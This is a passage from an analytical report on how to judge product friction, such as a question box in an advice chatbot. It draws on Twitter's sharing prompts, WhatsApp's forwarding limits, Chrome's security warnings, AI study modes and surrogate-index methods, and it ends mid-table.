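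Across all tweets, people said they slightly preferred the engagement ranking to chronological order. They preferred chronological order only for political tweets, and that difference was also modest. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time overall and 45% of the time for political tweets.

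So a metric can work reasonably well for people on average but badly for one kind of content. Similarly, a metric could be a good guide to most product changes but a poor guide to changes that add friction. Facebook seems to have reached a similar view of political posts. In 2021, according to a press report that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it stopped ranking these posts higher because they were likely to attract comments or shares.

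Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on stated preferences, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so in the study. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People can reflect on what they want and still choose to hear from those who agree with them, so a product that follows users' stated preferences might still drop a design that makes them question their own views.

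The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet in a survey, but in ordinary use they could have scrolled past most of them. The study measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether either feed leaves people better off after a year.

### What platforms add to engagement

Platforms already use signals other than engagement in ranking, including surveys about individual posts and quality scores, which paid raters or a classifier give to an item regardless of who sees it. Cunningham and colleagues held a workshop with seven platforms, five of which were using such surveys. The participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increase long-term retention, even though quality and predicted engagement often conflict. An internal Facebook analysis from 2019, for example, found that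 posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be of low quality.

Companies sometimes accept an early loss of engagement, which is encouraging for a team with a question box. But in these examples they expected better retention to make up for the loss, or had other reasons, such as keeping advertisers and regulators happy. Many of the participants also worked for platforms that use these signals, and the paper openly argues that the signals have unrealised potential.

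The participants also agreed that actions that take more effort tend to be a better sign of future retention. A long comment is a better sign than a short one, and a bookmark is better than a glance. People write long comments when they care about a post, so this pattern doesn't show that adding effort makes people return. Requiring everyone to write something would remove most of the information comments give about who cares.

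Platforms have more trouble measuring whether people are better off overall. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how often people report experiences such as harassment, but seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. If the effect of re-ranking a whole feed is usually too small to detect, the effect of adding one question box is unlikely to show up in a general survey of how people feel.

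### When retention corrects the bias

Retention can correct a misleading short test if people notice that the product has served them badly and blame it. Someone who clicks on a useless ad or a clickbait headline finds out within seconds. This happens many times a month, so they learn what to expect and can change their habits. With products like these, a team may only need to wait longer, although the Facebook example suggests that this can take more than a month and possibly up to two years.

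AI advice often gives people less chance to learn:

| Mistake by the AI | When the person finds out | Effect on return visits |
|---|---|---|
| It writes code that crashes | Within minutes | Probably a fall, if it keeps happening |
| It misses a price rise in a phone contract | After a year, if they check the bill | Perhaps a fall, but they may blame the phone company |
| It leaves an applicant's best experience out of a job application | Probably never, because employers rarely explain a rejection | Probably none |

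Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people can accurately estimate what they gain from a product overall. This is reasonable for short videos, because people know how they feel after an hour of watching them. It fails for the job application, because the applicant may wrongly think the letter was excellent. People who overestimate their gain can keep using a product that leaves them worse off than having no product, which can't happen in the researchers' model.

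In the invented test of the question box, the box saved 1,000 out of 50,000 people from the wrong contract, but 500 fewer people came back. Suppose that without the box, 60% of those 1,000 people eventually notice the higher bill, half of those who notice blame the chatbot, and half of those who blame it stop using it. The ordinary version then loses 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 150 people. If the 500 never return, the ordinary version still has 350 more users after several years, despite putting 1,000 more people on the wrong contract. If nobody notices the higher bill, the gap stays at 500, and a longer test only measures it more precisely.

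## Slowing designs that shipped and what became of them

Twitter (now X), WhatsApp and Google's Chrome browser have all released designs that slow people down and published figures on the results. AI companies have released some similar designs since 2025. Several of these designs protect people other than the user, unlike a question box that helps someone choose a phone contract.

### Twitter's prompt to read before sharing

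In June 2020, Twitter began testing a prompt for people about to retweet an article, or share it with their own followers. A company spokesperson told Consumer Reports that people who hadn't clicked on the link saw a message asking if they would like to open it first. They could still retweet without opening it. Garcia adds that the prompt was smaller after its first appearance.

Twitter judged its prompt to read articles before retweeting them by whether people opened the articles. Neowin (2020) reproduces the results the company posted that September. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some people decided not to retweet after opening the article, but Twitter didn't say how many. Nobody outside the company could check these figures. Twitter also didn't give a starting rate, so a 40% rise could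 mean that the share of people who opened an article went from 5% to 7%, or from 50% to 70%.

Some people may also have opened the link without reading the article, though the Consumer Reports journalist felt shamed into going back and reading a piece on a poll. Clicks on links are a common engagement metric, so this prompt may even have improved the usual metrics. That makes it a weak test of whether a design that slows users down will be kept when it makes those metrics worse.

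The Star's *Twitter to prompt users to read an article before they retweet it* (2020) reports that Twitter planned to release the prompt worldwide after the trial. In December 2020, the company still cited the prompt as a success while withdrawing another design that slowed users down.

### Twitter's switch from retweets to quote tweets

On 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, Twitter changed its retweet button to open a comment box. Adding a comment turned the retweet into a quote tweet. People could still send an ordinary retweet by leaving the box empty, though Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment* reports that many didn't realise this.

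Twitter (2020) measured a 23% fall in retweets, a 26% rise in quote tweets and a 20% fall in the two combined. These percentages imply that, out of every 100 shares before the change, about 94 were retweets and 6 were quote tweets. Afterwards there were about 72 retweets and 8 quote tweets. More than ten retweets disappeared for each quote tweet gained, so the change mainly reduced sharing.

Of the additional quote tweets, 45% contained a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. Twitter concluded that the prompt had not added context and restored the old button on 16 December.

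In November the company credited the 20% fall in sharing with slowing the spread of misleading information. In its December posts, which 9to5Mac quotes, it gave the same fall as one of its reasons for ending the change.

Twitter described no control group, and people probably share differently around an election, so the figures may partly reflect other causes. Outside researchers could study the change because tweets are public. *Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) analysed more than 160,000 tweets by US news outlets and found that sharing of news fell significantly, as did visits to the outlets' websites.

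Morales reports in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023), using an earlier version of the research, that retweets of news outlets fell by over 15% on average. They fell no more for outlets where misinformation is more common than for other outlets. Retweets of liberal outlets fell by over 20% and those of conservative outlets by 5%, because conservative users changed their behaviour less.

Friction that reduces all sharing equally has to prevent a lot of harm to be worthwhile. If 10 in every 100 shares are misleading and a prompt cuts both misleading and accurate shares by 15%, it prevents 1.5 misleading shares and 13.5 accurate ones. For the prompt to be worthwhile, each misleading share would have to do at least nine times as much harm as an accurate share does good.

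Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of affordance on deliberation when retweeting*, looked for signs that people were thinking harder after the change. Users took more time before they quoted a tweet, but their comments did not become longer or show better analysis or engagement with others. The extra time may have gone into using the comment box. People who had often written quote tweets before the change did become more thoughtful. A question box could likewise help only people who already like to explain their choices.

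Twitter was probably right to withdraw this design, because it slowed almost everyone who wanted to share something, with little sign that it improved what they shared.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider offensive replies

Twitter had better evidence for a prompt that it showed only to people about to post an offensive reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment with 219,052 users. When someone in the treatment group pressed "Reply" and an algorithm judged the text offensive, the person saw the reply again and could send, edit or delete it. Nobody saw the prompt more than twice a day. Human annotators had agreed with 95% of the algorithm's choices in an earlier sample.

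| Replies per user | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 |
| All replies sent | 198.8 | 201.5 |

Offensive replies fell by 6.4% with Twitter's prompt. The small rise in total replies could easily be chance, but the data were precise enough to rule out a drop of 1% or more at the usual 5% risk of error. The prompt would therefore have passed a guardrail that required total replies to fall by less than 1%.

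People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, only 37 became less offensive, and three became more offensive. In 18 cases people just disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

The published figures show roughly where the fall in offensive replies came from. On average, each user cancelled about 0.17 offensive replies and edited about 0.15 into something annotators found acceptable. People in the treatment group also wrote about 0.12 fewer replies that qualified for the prompt. These add up to 0.44, close to the measured fall of 0.40. However, the same algorithm triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies, so if people fooled it by disguising words with asterisks, up to 0.08 of the fall could be offensive replies that it missed.

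All three researchers worked for Twitter, which funded the study, and outsiders can't check the data. But the experiment had a randomly assigned control group and measured the behaviour that the prompt was supposed to change. Twitter released the prompt to people using its apps in English in May 2021.

The prompt interrupted about one reply in 100, so people who disliked it rarely saw it. It probably helped mainly the people who would have received the insults. Katsaros and colleagues expected senders to benefit too, by posting fewer tweets that they would later regret and delete, but deletions did not change. They don't know how the prompt affected people's experience of Twitter, and suggest that someone defending themselves might find it unjustified.

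### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages deliberately reduce use of the feature. Fortune (2019) reports that rumours of child abduction had spread over WhatsApp in India and led to mob lynchings. In July 2018 the company began testing a limit that let people forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, or five in India. After six months it introduced the limit of five everywhere, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018), a post the company later updated.

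In April 2020, WhatsApp went further and let people forward a message to only one chat at a time once it had been forwarded more than five times. People could still forward these messages widely by repeating the action (MacRumors, 2020). Reaching 20 chats took one action under the original global limit, four under the limit of five and 20 under the new rule.

WhatsApp judged both forwarding limits by how much people forwarded. It reports that the earlier limit reduced forwarded messages by 25%. After the second, a spokesperson said highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Star's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). Outsiders could not check either figure because most conversations are private.

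Fewer forwards don't necessarily mean fewer false beliefs, because the limits apply to all forwarded messages, and WhatsApp acknowledged that people also forward useful information, jokes and prayers. Accuracy was only part of the company's stated aim. It also wanted to keep the app for personal conversation, and said that some users found the volume of forwards overwhelming.

For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), outside researchers de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and collected images shared there. They simulated how the images spread using a model borrowed from epidemiology, and concluded that limits like WhatsApp's five-chat cap on forwarding could delay misinformation considerably but couldn't stop highly viral content. A delay may still be useful, since about 80% of the images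 they tracked circulated for two days or less, although some lasted for over two months.

People can also get round the limits. *Don't Break the Chain* analyses about 10 million messages from 1,101 political groups in Brazil. Among duplicates of items that WhatsApp had flagged as forwarded many times, 59% lacked the flag. According to WABetaInfo, a hidden counter in each message records how many times people have forwarded it. Someone who saves a video and posts it as a new message therefore probably restarts the count at zero.

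This affects the 70% figure as well. If 100 flagged messages become 30 flagged messages and 20 unflagged copies, the company's count falls by 70%, but the number of messages with that content falls by only 50%.

WhatsApp kept its forwarding limits. *WhatsApp limits how many chat groups messages can be forwarded to* (The Star, 2022) described a rule that let people forward a flagged message to only one group chat at a time. WhatsApp saw a 25% fall in forwarding as a success, while Twitter came to see a 20% fall in sharing as a drawback of its own design. The lynchings, and the government requests that de Freitas Melo and colleagues mention, help explain why WhatsApp was willing to see less activity as progress.

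### Chrome's security warnings

Chrome interrupts people with a warning page when it can't confirm that a connection to a website is private. An attacker may be intercepting the data, but a badly configured site can cause the same warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues describe how Google redesigned this page. They wanted people to understand the danger (comprehension) or, failing that, at least to turn back (adherence).

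The new warning used simpler words and a bright blue button for turning back. It hid the link for continuing to the site behind a plainer button marked "Advanced". The team tested different versions for a month in 2014 on people who used early releases of Chrome.

| Version | Share of warnings after which people turned back |
|---|---|
| Old words, old layout | 30.9% |
| New words, old layout | 32.1% |
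| New words, new layout, grey background | 58.3% |
| New words, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

The layout accounted for nearly all of the difference. Google released the grey version that August, and adherence among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%. The counts cover more than 20 million warnings in each period, but Google collected them itself, and only from people who shared usage statistics.

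The new wording barely improved comprehension. In a separate survey, 49% of people who saw it correctly said a hacker might read their email, compared with 38% for the old wording. But the question had only two answers, so guessing would have produced 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% correctly picked bank statements as the data at risk, the same as with the old wording. Most people thought everything on the list was at risk.

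Chrome therefore shows that a slowing design can change what people do without improving their understanding. Unlike cognitive forcing, Chrome's design lets users follow its advice with one click and slows those who want to reject it. An AI product that copied this layout would make recommendations easy to accept and hard to refuse, which could increase overreliance.

Turning back is the worse decision when a warning is a false alarm. Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings involved real attacks. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100 did, and that people respond to real and false alarms alike. A rise in adherence from 37% to 62% then means that, for every 10,000 warnings, 25 more people avoid an attack and 2,475 more turn away from a harmless connection. The design is worthwhile if an attack does at least 99 times as much harm as an abandoned visit. That may well be true for online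 banking, but it is less obvious for someone reading a film review.

The researchers worried that frustrated people might switch to another browser, as some participants in an earlier study of Firefox had asked to do. They couldn't count such people directly, so they watched Chrome's help centre and saw no complaints from users who couldn't find the link to continue.

### How attention fades

People can become used to a warning and stop reading it, which is called habituation. The Twitter experiment followed the same users over repeated prompts and measured something similar. People cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and they became more likely to send the reply unchanged each time they saw it again.

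This wasn't just because the most persistent offenders saw the most prompts. On their first prompt, people who went on to see five or more cancelled about as often as people who saw only one. People may have paid less attention to the prompt over time, or they may have learned to stop before writing a careless insult, so that they saw the prompt only when they meant what they wrote, and then sent it.

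Some evidence supports such learning. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people in the treatment group wrote a second reply that qualified for the prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. So the prompt could have become less persuasive on the qualifying replies people still wrote, even as they wrote fewer of them. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the prompt's wording and design over time.

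Chrome's warning kept more of its effect. Adherence was still 61% several months after release, one percentage point lower than at the start. Most users saw no more than one such warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to it. The layout may also have helped, because a bright button can guide someone who has stopped reading. In earlier data on Chrome's warnings, people made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds.

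A question box depends on people's attention, so repetition is more likely to make it fail. Someone comparing phone contracts may see the box once in two years, but a programmer whose coding assistant asks a similar question before every suggestion could see it dozens of times a day and would probably learn to dismiss it within a week.

### Break reminders and study modes

AI companies have mostly added friction that users can decline. In July 2025, OpenAI introduced a study mode in ChatGPT that gives students hints and guiding questions before a full solution. Students can turn it on or off at any time. Google added a similar mode called Guided Learning to its Gemini chatbot in August 2025, and Anthropic introduced learning modes for Claude the same year. In August 2025, OpenAI also began asking ChatGPT users during long sessions whether it was a good time to stop. Users can dismiss these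 break reminders with a click.

OpenAI announced study mode and the break reminders without publishing a controlled test of either. The launches show that an AI company will release some features that slow users down, but they aren't evidence that those features work.

Both features also do little harm to the usual metrics. If few people turn on a study mode, it barely changes average return visits, even if those people come back less often. A break reminder may end a session sooner, but a person who comes back the next day still counts as a daily user.

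Making a study mode optional also limits its benefits. Students who choose it probably already want to work through problems, and a student with an essay due at midnight can switch it off just when it would require the most effort. An optional mode does little for people who dislike effortful thinking, whom Buçinca and colleagues thought might need a stricter design.

If students who choose to use a study mode get better marks than those who don't, the difference may reflect their motivation rather than the mode's effect. Counting how many people stop after seeing a break reminder doesn't establish whether they were glad to stop. Someone who was about to finish a job application might have been better off continuing.

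### What the surviving designs have in common

The table compares the designs for which companies published results.

| Design | Best evidence of benefit | When people met it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to read an article | More articles opened (company figure) | When retweeting a link they hadn't opened | Twitter released it |
| Switch to quote tweets | Less sharing, with no general improvement in comments | Every time they pressed retweet | Twitter withdrew it after eight weeks |
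| Prompt on offensive replies | 6.4% fewer offensive replies in a randomised test | On about one reply in 100 | Twitter released it |
| Forwarding limits | Fewer forwards (company figures) | When forwarding to several chats | WhatsApp kept and tightened them |
| Chrome's warning | Adherence up from 37% to 62% | At most about once a month, for most users | Google made it the standard warning |

A measured outcome seems to have helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient. WhatsApp kept its limits without showing that people believed fewer rumours. During the 2020 election, Twitter also required its staff to add an explanation to each trending topic before showing it in users' personalised lists. Users reported significantly fewer problems with trends, yet Twitter dropped the requirement because it left too few topics to show. (Fewer topics would also produce fewer reports, so the benefit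 may have been smaller than it looked.)

Concern about misinformation prompted both WhatsApp's limits and Twitter's quote-tweet change, so outside pressure doesn't neatly separate the cases either. But the election passed within weeks, while governments still had reason to worry about violent rumours. A company may keep an unpopular design as long as outside pressure for it continues.

Whether users could choose to continue explains even less, because all five designs let them. Someone could still send the insult, click through the security warning or forward a rumour one chat at a time. That option was more obvious in some designs than in others, and confusion over ordinary retweets may have made the quote-tweet change a bigger obstacle than Twitter intended.

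The clearest difference between the withdrawn design and the others is how often people met the friction. The design that Twitter withdrew interrupted a common action every time, while the others applied to particular situations, such as an unopened link or a suspicious connection. Targeting friction this way means that people meet less of it overall and that what they do meet is more likely to be useful, but we can't separate the effects of these two advantages using these cases. Because the table includes only one withdrawn design, anything peculiar to that design will appear to explain its failure.

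The sample is also selective. Katsaros and colleagues list six other platforms with similar prompts (Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok), none of which had shared detailed findings. Companies have more reason to publicise a successful design than one they abandoned after an A/B test. If a company tests 20 slowing designs, drops 17 and announces the other three, outsiders see three successes and can't calculate what share of the designs survived. The quote-tweet change failed publicly because Twitter had already shown it to everyone who pressed the retweet button.

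## Choosing an outcome to measure

Twitter judged one of its prompts by how many people opened an article and another by how many offensive replies people sent. A team with a question box also has to decide what the box is for and how to measure that. The phone-contract chatbot's logs don't record who ended up with the cheaper contract, but the team can measure this outcome in several other ways, which differ in cost and in how they can mislead.

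### Known answers and later results

Accuracy on comparisons the team has already solved is the fastest outcome to collect. The team can plant errors in a laboratory test, but it can't knowingly mislead users of the live product who are about to sign a contract, so there it has to look for mistakes the chatbot makes by itself. It can draw a random sample of real comparisons from both versions, ask the users which contract they picked, and pay someone to work out the two-year costs without knowing which version each user had. If each comparison takes ten minutes to check and the checker earns £30 an hour, 2,000 comparisons cost £10,000. A thumbs-up is free to collect, but £10,000 is small compared with the value of the box in the invented test, which was £1.95 per user, or nearly £100,000 for the 50,000 people who had it.

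A known answer is only as reliable as its definition. Someone who lives in a valley may sensibly pay more for the network with better reception. If the question box reminds people to consider reception, some will choose the more expensive contract for a good reason, and a checker who looks only at price will count those choices as mistakes. The checker should therefore judge each choice against everything the person told the chatbot.

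Later events can also show whether a decision was right. A shopper returns a purchase, a customer reopens a support ticket, or someone cancels a phone contract in its first two weeks. These records take little work to collect once the team has linked them to the chatbot's logs, but they include only the mistakes that people notice and act on. A design that makes people think may help them notice more. Suppose a support chatbot answers 1,000 customers, and 100 of them leave with a wrong answer. If 60% of those customers reopen their tickets, the team sees 60 reopened tickets. With a question box, only 80 customers leave with a wrong answer, but because they have thought harder about the problem, 80% of them reopen their tickets. Reopened tickets rise to 64, although wrong answers have fallen by a fifth. A team can estimate how many wrong answers went unreported by checking a sample of the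 tickets that nobody reopened.

Teams could also ask users to judge the decision once they know the result, like the ratings after a house tour that Nkoom recommends. For the phone contract, the team could write to people after 13 months, show them what they have paid and what the other contract would have cost, and ask whether they would make the same choice again. Most people would need the second figure to answer. Few will reply after so long, and those who do may not be typical. Nkoom also proposes an earlier warning sign of overreliance, where users accept most recommendations but seldom open the explanations. However, the same pattern appears when users accept good recommendations without reading the explanations.

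For a tutoring product, the best outcome to measure is how well students solve new problems without the chatbot. The team has to write the problems and persuade students to take a test, and the students who learned least may not turn up. Unaided performance is the wrong outcome for a product that people use to avoid learning about something, such as phone tariffs.

### Success inferred from behaviour

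If the team can't check answers or wait for results, it can try to infer success from what people do on the screen. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, describe how Microsoft does this for search pages on which an AI answers the question directly:

1. Trained judges watched video recordings of whole search sessions, studied the logs, and marked each query and session as successful or unsuccessful.
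2. Models learned to predict these judgments from clicks, scrolling, time on the page, and whether the person rephrased the query in a way that suggested a struggle.
3. The Session Success Rate is the share of queries in a session that the model predicts were successful.

Clicks alone would have been a poor measure of success. The judges marked 53% of the queries without a click as successful, because the page had already given the answer. They also marked 6.5% of the queries with a click as failures. The researchers deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these shares don't describe ordinary traffic. The models' predictions often differed from the judges' ratings. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, was 75% for queries and 68% for sessions, compared with 50% for guessing.

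An experiment can tolerate such errors if they are equally common in both versions, but friction could make them more common in one. The models treat extensive scanning and rephrased queries as signs of trouble, so a design that persuades people to check an answer against other sources may look like a failure. Hwang and colleagues don't use the metric when a change affects whether the page can supply the data the metric needs, and adding a question box might be such a change.

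The judges can also miss failures, because they infer success from what they can see. If someone leaves after reading a confident AI summary that omits a price rise, a judge would probably record a success.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

Surveying people avoids having to guess how they feel, but surveys reach few of them. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), Li, He and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at the Chinese company Kuaishou, describe a short-video recommender that learns from survey answers. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" once a viewer has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The viewer can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap while the video keeps playing.

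The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers tap an answer on fewer than 2% of those, so the company gets an answer for fewer than one view in 10,000. These answers would have almost no influence on the model if the company mixed them with its data on clicks and watch time, so the researchers built a separate part of the model for them, which adjusts the main ranking.

They compared the new system with the existing one for seven days in two parts of the product:

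| Change with survey training | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Survey satisfaction | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Survey dissatisfaction | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |

The timing of a survey limits what it can measure. Someone may be satisfied with each of 40 videos and still regret spending the evening on them. A survey that appears right after a chatbot recommends a phone contract measures little more than a thumbs-up button would, because the person has learned nothing new about the contract. The survey becomes more informative the longer the team waits, but fewer people answer it.

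### Checking a value measure against engagement

Both teams used engagement to check whether they were measuring value. Li and colleagues found that people who said they were satisfied with a video showed more positive behaviour on it than usual, and those who were dissatisfied showed less. They cited gains in watch time and time in the app as a sign of "sustained user value".

Hwang and colleagues compared their metric with sessions per user, which Bing adopted to avoid rewarding bad search results. They chose 12 experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly and treated that change as the correct answer.

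| Type of change | Success rate agreed | No clear movement | Success rate disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The success rate moved clearly in eight experiments, and in seven of them it moved in the same direction as sessions per user. If its direction were random, at least seven matches would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the two metrics are probably related. But most of these experiments tested changes to ranking, and a question box is a different kind of change. In the two experiments that tested other changes, the metrics moved in the same direction once and in opposite directions once.

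Checking a measure of value against engagement is reasonable up to a point. People tend to return to things that help them, so a measure with no relation to return visits would be suspicious. But a team needs a separate measure for the cases in which value and engagement move in different directions, and in those cases the check penalizes a correct measure for disagreeing with engagement. Suppose that sessions per user moves in the opposite direction from value in ten of 100 experiments. A perfect measure of value would agree with sessions per user 90 times, while a measure that merely copied sessions per user would agree 100 times, so the check would rank the copy higher.

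Either metric could therefore be wrong in the one case where they disagree, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove either one identifies satisfaction. Across roughly 4,000 other experiments, the success rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. This sensitivity lets Microsoft run smaller and faster tests, but it isn't evidence that the success rate is valid, because message counts are sensitive too.

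The rise in watch time at Kuaishou is just as ambiguous, since people may also watch longer because videos have become harder to resist. The result shows that a company can train on survey answers without losing watch time, which will make the method easy to adopt. But it doesn't show what the company would have done if satisfaction had risen and watch time had fallen, as may happen when a team's friction works.

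A better way to check a metric is to try it on experiments whose answer is known for other reasons. Sigerson and colleagues mention a test in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. People at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually came back less often. A good measure of success should fall as soon as the results get worse. The phone-contract team could similarly use its checked comparisons to see whether a proposed metric is higher for people who chose well.

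### Predicting a late outcome

Some outcomes arrive too late for any test, so the team has to predict them from a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several early measures into one prediction. For the phone-contract chatbot, the method would work like this:

1. The team takes past users whose later bills it knows and fits a model that predicts, from their early behaviour, whether they ended up with the cheaper contract.
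2. It runs a short A/B test and records the same kinds of early behaviour in both versions.
3. It uses the model to predict the outcome for each person in the test. This prediction is the surrogate index.
4. It subtracts the average index for the ordinary version from the average for the question box.

With a linear model, this means multiplying the box's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the model and adding the results.

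Athey and colleagues tried the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme whose organisers had randomly assigned 5,445 welfare recipients in Riverside to take part or not. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them with a model based on data about people in three other places. Eighteen months of data gave an estimate close to the actual effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) 35% smaller. The nine-year average includes the first 18 months, so a sixth of the outcome was already known.

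The method relies on three assumptions. Let W be the version a person gets, S their early behaviour, X what the team knew about them beforehand, and Y the late outcome. P records whether they belong to the experiment (E) or the past data (O). The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and whatever follows the vertical bar is held fixed. Y(1) and S(1) are what would happen to a person with the question box, and Y(0) and S(0) what would happen without it. The surrogate index is

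μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, P = O],

which is the average outcome among past users with the same early behaviour and background. The assumptions are:

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E. Among similar people in the experiment, the version they get is unrelated to how they would have behaved or fared with either version. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E. Once the team knows a person's early behaviour and background, learning which version they had tells it nothing more about the outcome.
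- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early behaviour and background lead to the same outcomes in the experiment as in the past data.

The past data must also contain every kind of early behaviour that occurs in the experiment. A question box breaks this condition if the team wants to use what people write in it, because no past user has written an answer before seeing the recommendation. The model therefore can't learn what a good or bad first answer predicts.

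Athey and colleagues prove that a team can't use the data to test whether the assumptions hold if the experiment lacks the late outcome and the past data lack the treatment. The team then has to argue that the assumptions hold or wait for the late outcome in at least a few experiments.

### How a surrogate gets friction backwards

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend for a design that changes how people think. Suppose the team uses one early measure, which is whether people accept the recommendation immediately. In the past data, 92% of those who did so ended up with the cheaper contract, compared with 82% of those who hesitated. Acceptance predicts success because people hesitated mainly when the contracts were hard to compare. The team now tests the question box, with these invented results:

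| | Ordinary version | Question box |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted immediately | 80% | 60% |
| Got the cheaper contract, among those who accepted immediately | 92% | 94% |
| Got the cheaper contract, among those who hesitated | 82% | 89% |
| Got the cheaper contract, as predicted from past data | 90% | 88% |
| Got the cheaper contract, actual result | 90% | 92% |

For the box, the surrogate index predicts 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 82% = 88%, a loss of 2 points. The actual result is 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 89% = 92%, a gain of 2 points. Many of the people who hesitate because of the box have easy contracts and are checking the sum, but the index treats them like those who used to hesitate over difficult contracts. The box also helps people in ways that acceptance doesn't capture, which adds 4 points to the actual result. Within each version, people who accept immediately still do better, so the surrogate looks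 sound until the later bills arrive.

The error can also make useless friction look effective. Suppose that 30% of past users opened the clause on price rises, and that 97% of them got the cheaper contract, compared with 87% of the rest. The overall rate is again 90%. If a team then makes everyone open the clause before seeing a recommendation, the index predicts that 97% will get the cheaper contract. But if most people scroll past the clause unread and a few give up and guess, the actual rate might be 89%. Athey and colleagues describe the same danger in advertising, where clicks on informative adverts predict purchases, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product.

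Medical researchers call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac death. Regulators approved it on that basis, but later trials linked it to a significantly higher risk of cardiac death. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that this can happen when a treatment affects survival directly as well as through the surrogate. The question box also has an effect that doesn't go through the surrogate when it makes people check a sum without changing whether they accept.

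Using several early measures can reduce the problem. The phone-contract team could combine acceptance with whether people opened the price clause and how long they spent on it. But adding measures doesn't remove the effect of hidden differences between people. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues pointed out that people with more free time use a product more both now and later, so early use can predict later use even if increasing early use wouldn't increase later use. In a 21-month experiment with adverts on the radio service Pandora, statistical methods that relied on ordinary user data often produced inaccurate estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for dealing with such hidden causes.

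Permanence also makes the design's effect harder to predict. GAIN was a programme that people took part in and then left, but the question box would still be there in month six. If people are typing anything to get past it by then, a prediction based on their first two weeks will be too favourable.

### What successful surrogates have predicted

Surrogates often work well for ordinary business decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after the first month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target had no detectable benefit.

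The Netflix analysis of 200 tests, which found that two-week and two-month decisions usually agree, is less relevant to friction than it sounds. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. Of the changes that the prediction would have launched, 79% also passed on the full 63 days. It missed 35% of the changes that deserved to launch, and never favoured one that proved significantly harmful. (The reported agreement of 95% seems slightly high. Significant results were so much rarer in the predictions than in the full data that the two could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time.)

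The early and late measures in this study are the same metric over different periods, so the study shows that two weeks of data on a metric can predict its value over two months. It does not show whether the metric reflects any benefit to the user.

A company can test a candidate metric on past experiments before adopting it. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past A/B tests to compare a new metric with its existing one. For each metric, the researchers estimated how much the company's main long-term measure would have gained if Netflix had used that metric to decide which changes to launch. They chose tests that resembled the future ones they wanted to judge. A team with a question box would likewise need past tests of features that slow users down, with records of the outcome for users.

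### Whether more use goes with better lives

In some products, engagement could itself be a useful surrogate. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection between engagement and functional outcomes among 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. When they started and again after four weeks, users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and sleep, and reported how many days in the past week they had left home.

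All four measures improved on average. The table shows how much of the variation in later answers each usage count explained, after controlling for people's starting answers.

| Use over four weeks | Life satisfaction | Relationships | Sleep | Days out of the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
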